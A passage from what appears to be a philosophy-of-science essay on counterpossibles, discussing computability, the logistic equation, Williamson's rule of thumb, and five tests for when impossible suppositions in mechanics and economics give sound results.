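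If all counterpossibles were true, every undecidable problem would reduce to every other, and the theory of relative computability would have no differences to study. Jenny thinks philosophers should be humble enough to reject a view of counterfactuals with this consequence.

We can also compare the problems without supposing anything impossible. A computer attached to an "oracle", a store of correct answers about validity, could work out which programs halt, but not which sentences of arithmetic are true. Jenny grants that this account sorts the problems correctly, but objects that people need the counterfactual to understand what the account describes. Hartley Rogers's standard textbook, for example, relies on the informal idea to show that a narrower definition leaves out some cases.

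In *The Counterpossibles of Science Versus the Science of Counterpossibles*, Dohrn replies that an intuition can guide mathematicians to the right definition without being strictly true. They need an argument from "validity is decidable" to "halting is decidable", but it need not consider whether validity could be decidable. Dohrn also points out that Rogers never explicitly denies a counterfactual of this kind.

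Peter Tan and Brian McLoone take their examples from scientific models. In one of Tan's examples, two models treat water as a continuous fluid, although it consists of molecules. The models assign it different viscosities, and the first predicts the behaviour of real waves better. Tan concludes that the statement "if water were continuous, it would behave as the second model predicts" is false.

McLoone uses the logistic equation, which describes how a population $N$ grows in a habitat that can support $K$ animals:

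$$\frac{dN}{dt}=rN\left(1-\frac NK\right).$$

Here $r$ is the rate of growth when there is plenty of room. Calculus requires $N$ to vary continuously, so a rabbit population that obeyed the equation would at some moment contain 50.3 rabbits. The tax on one of a hundred towns involved a similar fiction, because the firm employed about a tenth of a worker less.

McLoone, Grützner and Stuart (2022), in *Counterpossibles in Science*, asked biologists about such rabbits. Of the 76 who judged whether the population would eventually equal $K$, 51 said it would. Of the 68 who judged whether it would go extinct, 54 said it would not. Those who explained their answers generally appealed to the mathematics.

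McLoone and colleagues put many of the 25 dissenting answers to the first question down to a misunderstanding, because these biologists thought that the population approaches $K$ without reaching it. But the biologists were right. With $K=100$, $r=1$ per year and 10 rabbits at the start, the solution is

$$N=\frac{100}{1+9e^{-t}},$$

which is 99.7 after eight years and never exactly 100.

The survey is good evidence that biologists work out what follows from the equation. It is weaker evidence against Williamson, because 35 of the 69 who classified fractional rabbits thought them metaphysically possible, so for them the question was not about a counterpossible. Dohrn also doubts that the counterfactual adds anything to the plainer statements that the equation has certain mathematical consequences and that real rabbits behave similarly.

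### Williamson's rule of thumb

Williamson thinks some counterpossibles seem false because we rely on a rule of thumb. To judge "if A, then B", we imagine A and ask whether we would then accept B. If we would reject B, we reject the statement. The rule usually works when A is possible, but an impossible A can lead both to B and to its opposite, and we tend to stop at whichever we reach first.

For example, "if 289 were divisible by 3, 290 would be too" sounds false, because the number after a multiple of 3 is never a multiple of 3. But 288 is divisible by 3. If 289 were too, their difference, 1, would be divisible by 3, and so would 289 + 1, which is 290.

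Mathematicians sometimes need an impossible supposition to have contradictory consequences. To prove that there is no largest prime, they might suppose that 5 is the largest. Then the only primes are 2, 3 and 5. None of them divides $1\times2\times3\times4\times5+1=121$, so 121 would be prime, but it would also not be prime, because it is larger than 5. (It is actually $11\times11$.) The same reasoning works for any supposed largest prime. Williamson objects that Nolan's approach puts such proofs in doubt, because an impossible world in which 5 is the largest prime need not contain everything that follows from this.

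Berto, French and colleagues defend the common-sense view that some counterpossibles are true and others false. Other philosophers offer a compromise. A physics teacher might say that if the classical theory of the atom had been true, a certain experiment would have shown no sign of spin. Dohrn suggests that the teacher's claim may describe what a physicist could have predicted before anyone knew the outcome. *Counterpossibles (not only) for dispositionalists* extends this reading to all counterpossibles that are not trivially true. The reading suits the history of science better than the valuer's calculation, because the valuer knows from the start that her supposition is impossible.

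We can find out which fictions are sound without settling this dispute. If Williamson is right, sound and unsound counterpossibles are equally true, so something other than truth must separate them. If Nolan is right, we have to decide which impossible worlds are closest, which depends on what we hold fixed. Kocurek's proposal that we change the meanings of some words leaves us a similar choice. *Against Vacuism* argues that we always drop some background assumptions to make room for a supposition, and that counterpossibles look trivial only if we fail to do this. Choosing what to drop is easy for the house, but much harder when we suppose that 289 is divisible by 3.

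### Which suppositions are strictly impossible?

Most of the suppositions in mechanics and economics are not counterpossibles, because what they suppose could happen. A lever in balance could turn, and a government could tax apples. A bridge support could give way, which would break a constraint but no law of mechanics. The price of apples could stay at 20 euros when demand rises, causing a shortage, as sometimes happens when governments fix prices. Pears could keep their old price while orchard rents rose if someone subsidised the pears.

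A ball that peaks at 5.5 m and returns after 2 s breaks a law of motion. In a project summary from the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS 2018), Tan calls counterfactuals about different laws "counternomics", such as the claim that water would be a gas at room temperature if there were no hydrogen bonding. Counternomics are counterpossibles only if the laws of nature are necessary.

A few of the suppositions do lead to a contradiction if we take them literally.

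- A body on the rising platform moves sideways in no time. It would have to be in two places at one instant.
- A 1 kg ball has a velocity of 10 m/s and a momentum of 11 kg m/s. Butterfield introduces momentum by a definition, which for the ball makes it mass times velocity.
- A household with 100 euros to spend raises its spending on apples from 20 euros to 25 and still spends 80 on everything else. The total would be both 100 and 105.

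As with partial derivatives, nobody has to assert these contradictions. Economists, for example, can leave the household's total spending unspecified until they add the other markets back to the model.

### Five tests

The cases in mechanics and economics suggest five tests for any impossible variation.

1. A rule that does not depend on the answer determines what stays fixed.
2. We can state the conclusion without mentioning the impossible change.
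3. The effects we leave out shrink with the square of the change, or are small compared with the total that answers our question.
4. What we vary hardly affects what we hold fixed, or settles down long before that has time to change.
5. Somebody can check the result by a method that does not use the fiction.

One test is whether we know what stays fixed when we make the supposition. Virtual displacements on the platform pass because we always freeze time and leave every force unchanged. The question of how many apples people would buy at 23 euros fails until we know why the price rose.

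One test is whether the conclusion can be restated without the impossible supposition. The comparison of the ball's real path with its rivals passes, because it leads to $\ddot y=-10$, an equation about the real path alone. The usual demand curve for bread fails when we apply it to a whole country with no idle workers or land, because it implies that people would buy more than the country can produce. The impossibility is then part of the conclusion.

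One of Tan's examples is that diamond would conduct electricity better if its atoms were not covalently bonded. This supposition is impossible because nothing without such bonds would be diamond. Dohrn restates the example as a claim about the matter that is now diamond, which would conduct better if someone undid the bonds. Dohrn allows that this strategy may not work for the explanations in *How Mathematics Can Make a Difference* (Baron, Colyvan and Ripley, 2017), which depend on supposing that mathematics itself was different.

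A restatement also has to preserve the result. Jenny considers replacing the supposition that a problem is decidable with the supposition that there is a machine that takes a minute over its first step, half a minute over its second, and so on, finishing infinitely many steps in two minutes. Such a machine seems metaphysically possible. But it could solve two problems neither of which reduces to the other, so the restatement would wrongly imply that each does.

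One test is how much the supposition leaves out. Calculating the apple grower's profit with output held fixed passes, because the error is second-order. The partial analysis of the tax in one of a hundred towns fails if we ask what workers lose, because it leaves out their entire loss.

A calculation that is sound for one question may be unsound for another. A bead at the top or bottom of a circular wire is in equilibrium because gravity does no first-order work when it moves. To find out whether the bead will return after a small push, we need the second-order work. When the bead moves 0.1 m, gravity does −0.05 joules of work if it started at the bottom and +0.05 joules if it started at the top, so only the bead at the bottom returns.

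**Independence and speed.** Holding the orchards fixed when analysing the apple market is sound if the price adjusts much faster than the orchards do, and unsound if the price adjusts as slowly as they do.

We can't tell whether a system passes by studying that system alone. In Eagle's example, if we treat a mosquito net and one mosquito as an isolated system, physics may imply that the net will stop the mosquito. But the laws of physics also allow something from outside to make a hole in the net, and we need other knowledge to judge that this is unlikely. Similarly, according to *Counterfactuals in the Real World*, scientists typically choose the conditions for a model built from differential equations by relying on earlier experiments. Those experiments showed what does and doesn't change inside the system when someone alters its surroundings.

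One test is whether a fiction can be checked separately. The force on the lever's pivot passes, because we can put a force gauge under the pivot and see whether it reads 500 N. The law that people buy less when the price rises, other things equal, fails if its defender answers every exception with "something must have interfered". A fiction can pass this test and still do badly when it is checked. The vakonomic equations for a rolling ball make predictions that anyone can check, but experiments on a turntable counted against them.

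### Which tests are necessary?

A sound fiction needs a rule for what stays fixed, because otherwise there is no single result that could be right or wrong. But having such a rule is not enough, since Kozlov's exact rule for choosing rival paths gives the wrong motion for rolling balls.

We must also be able to state the conclusion without mentioning the impossible change, or it will not describe the actual world. This test is not sufficient either, because "The workers lose nothing" passes it and is false.

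A fiction is sound if we can *derive* its conclusion without it from premises we know to be true, because the fiction is then only a shortcut. We did this for $z=x+y$ by substituting $2x$ for $y$ at the start. Butterfield does it for Hamilton's principle, but only for what he calls simple systems, and the rolling coin is not one of them. The premises need evidence too. As Cartwright's criticism of Heckman showed, a slope measured from frosts may not hold for a tax.

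The effect of what we leave out has to be small in the final answer, but it need not be small at every step. A figure of 3,000 euros is 20 per cent too high as a forecast for a larger house on the same plot, but it is exactly right as a step in the calculation, because the valuer then subtracts 500 euros. For the same reason, Schlicht applied his isolation principle only to final results.

Independence between the quantities helps, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for a sound fiction. Virtual work gives the right condition for balance even though the two ends of a rigid lever can't move separately at all. The taxed town hardly affects wages elsewhere, but the partial analysis is completely wrong about the workers' loss. Weak or slow connections are useful because they often let us judge that an omission is small when we cannot calculate its size.

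A fiction can give a correct result that nobody is able to check, but without some check of either the result or the premises, we have no good reason to believe that it has. One successful check may not be enough. When we compared only paths shaped like half a sine wave, we got a peak of 5.16 m for a ball that reaches 5 m, and someone measuring to the nearest half metre would miss the error. The check must also concern the conclusion we want to draw. An accurate forecast of the wage in the taxed town is no evidence about the workers' total loss.

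An instrumentalist treats a theory as a tool and asks only whether it is useful. Butterfield allows people to use Hamilton's principle this way once they have eliminated the rival paths. Eagle holds that causal models are indispensable in practice, for example in medicine, although nothing in fundamental physics obviously corresponds to them.

Usefulness is a good reason to keep using a fiction where it has already worked, but not enough reason to use it for something new. An estimate of a tuition subsidy's effect that holds wages fixed is a reasonable guide if only a few students receive the money, but it is far too high for a national subsidy. An instrumentalist can rightly say that the estimate was never useful for national policy, but a government needs to know this before it spends the money. To find out, it has to ask what the calculation held fixed and whether the policy would change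 it.

### Results for the four cases

| | Virtual displacements | Least action | Comparative statics | Partial equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule for what stays fixed | Yes: time and all forces | Yes, but rolling bodies need evidence for the choice of rule | Yes for a tax, no for an unexplained price rise | Yes: the other markets |
| Conclusion without the fiction | Yes: a force or a condition for balance | Yes: an equation of motion | Yes: the new price and sales | Usually, but not for a whole country's usual demand curve |
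| Small omissions | Yes, for small, reversible displacements | Yes, for paths close to the real one | Yes, if people respond to the policy as they did in past data | Depends on the market and the question |
| Independence or speed | No, and not needed | No, and not needed | Yes, if the policy does not shift the curves in other ways | Only for weak links or short periods |
| Separate check | Yes: a force gauge | Yes: measured motions | Yes, if nothing else changes at the same time | Easier for one price than for a national total |

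Mechanics does better than economics in the table because physicists know from the constraint equation exactly what they left out when they froze the platform, while economists often have to estimate how much the price of pears will move. How close the suppositions are to being possible doesn't explain the difference. A body that moves in no time is a contradiction if taken literally, yet the method gives exact results for the platform. Pears could easily keep their old price, but assuming that they do makes the forecast for apples wrong by a tenth of the price rise.
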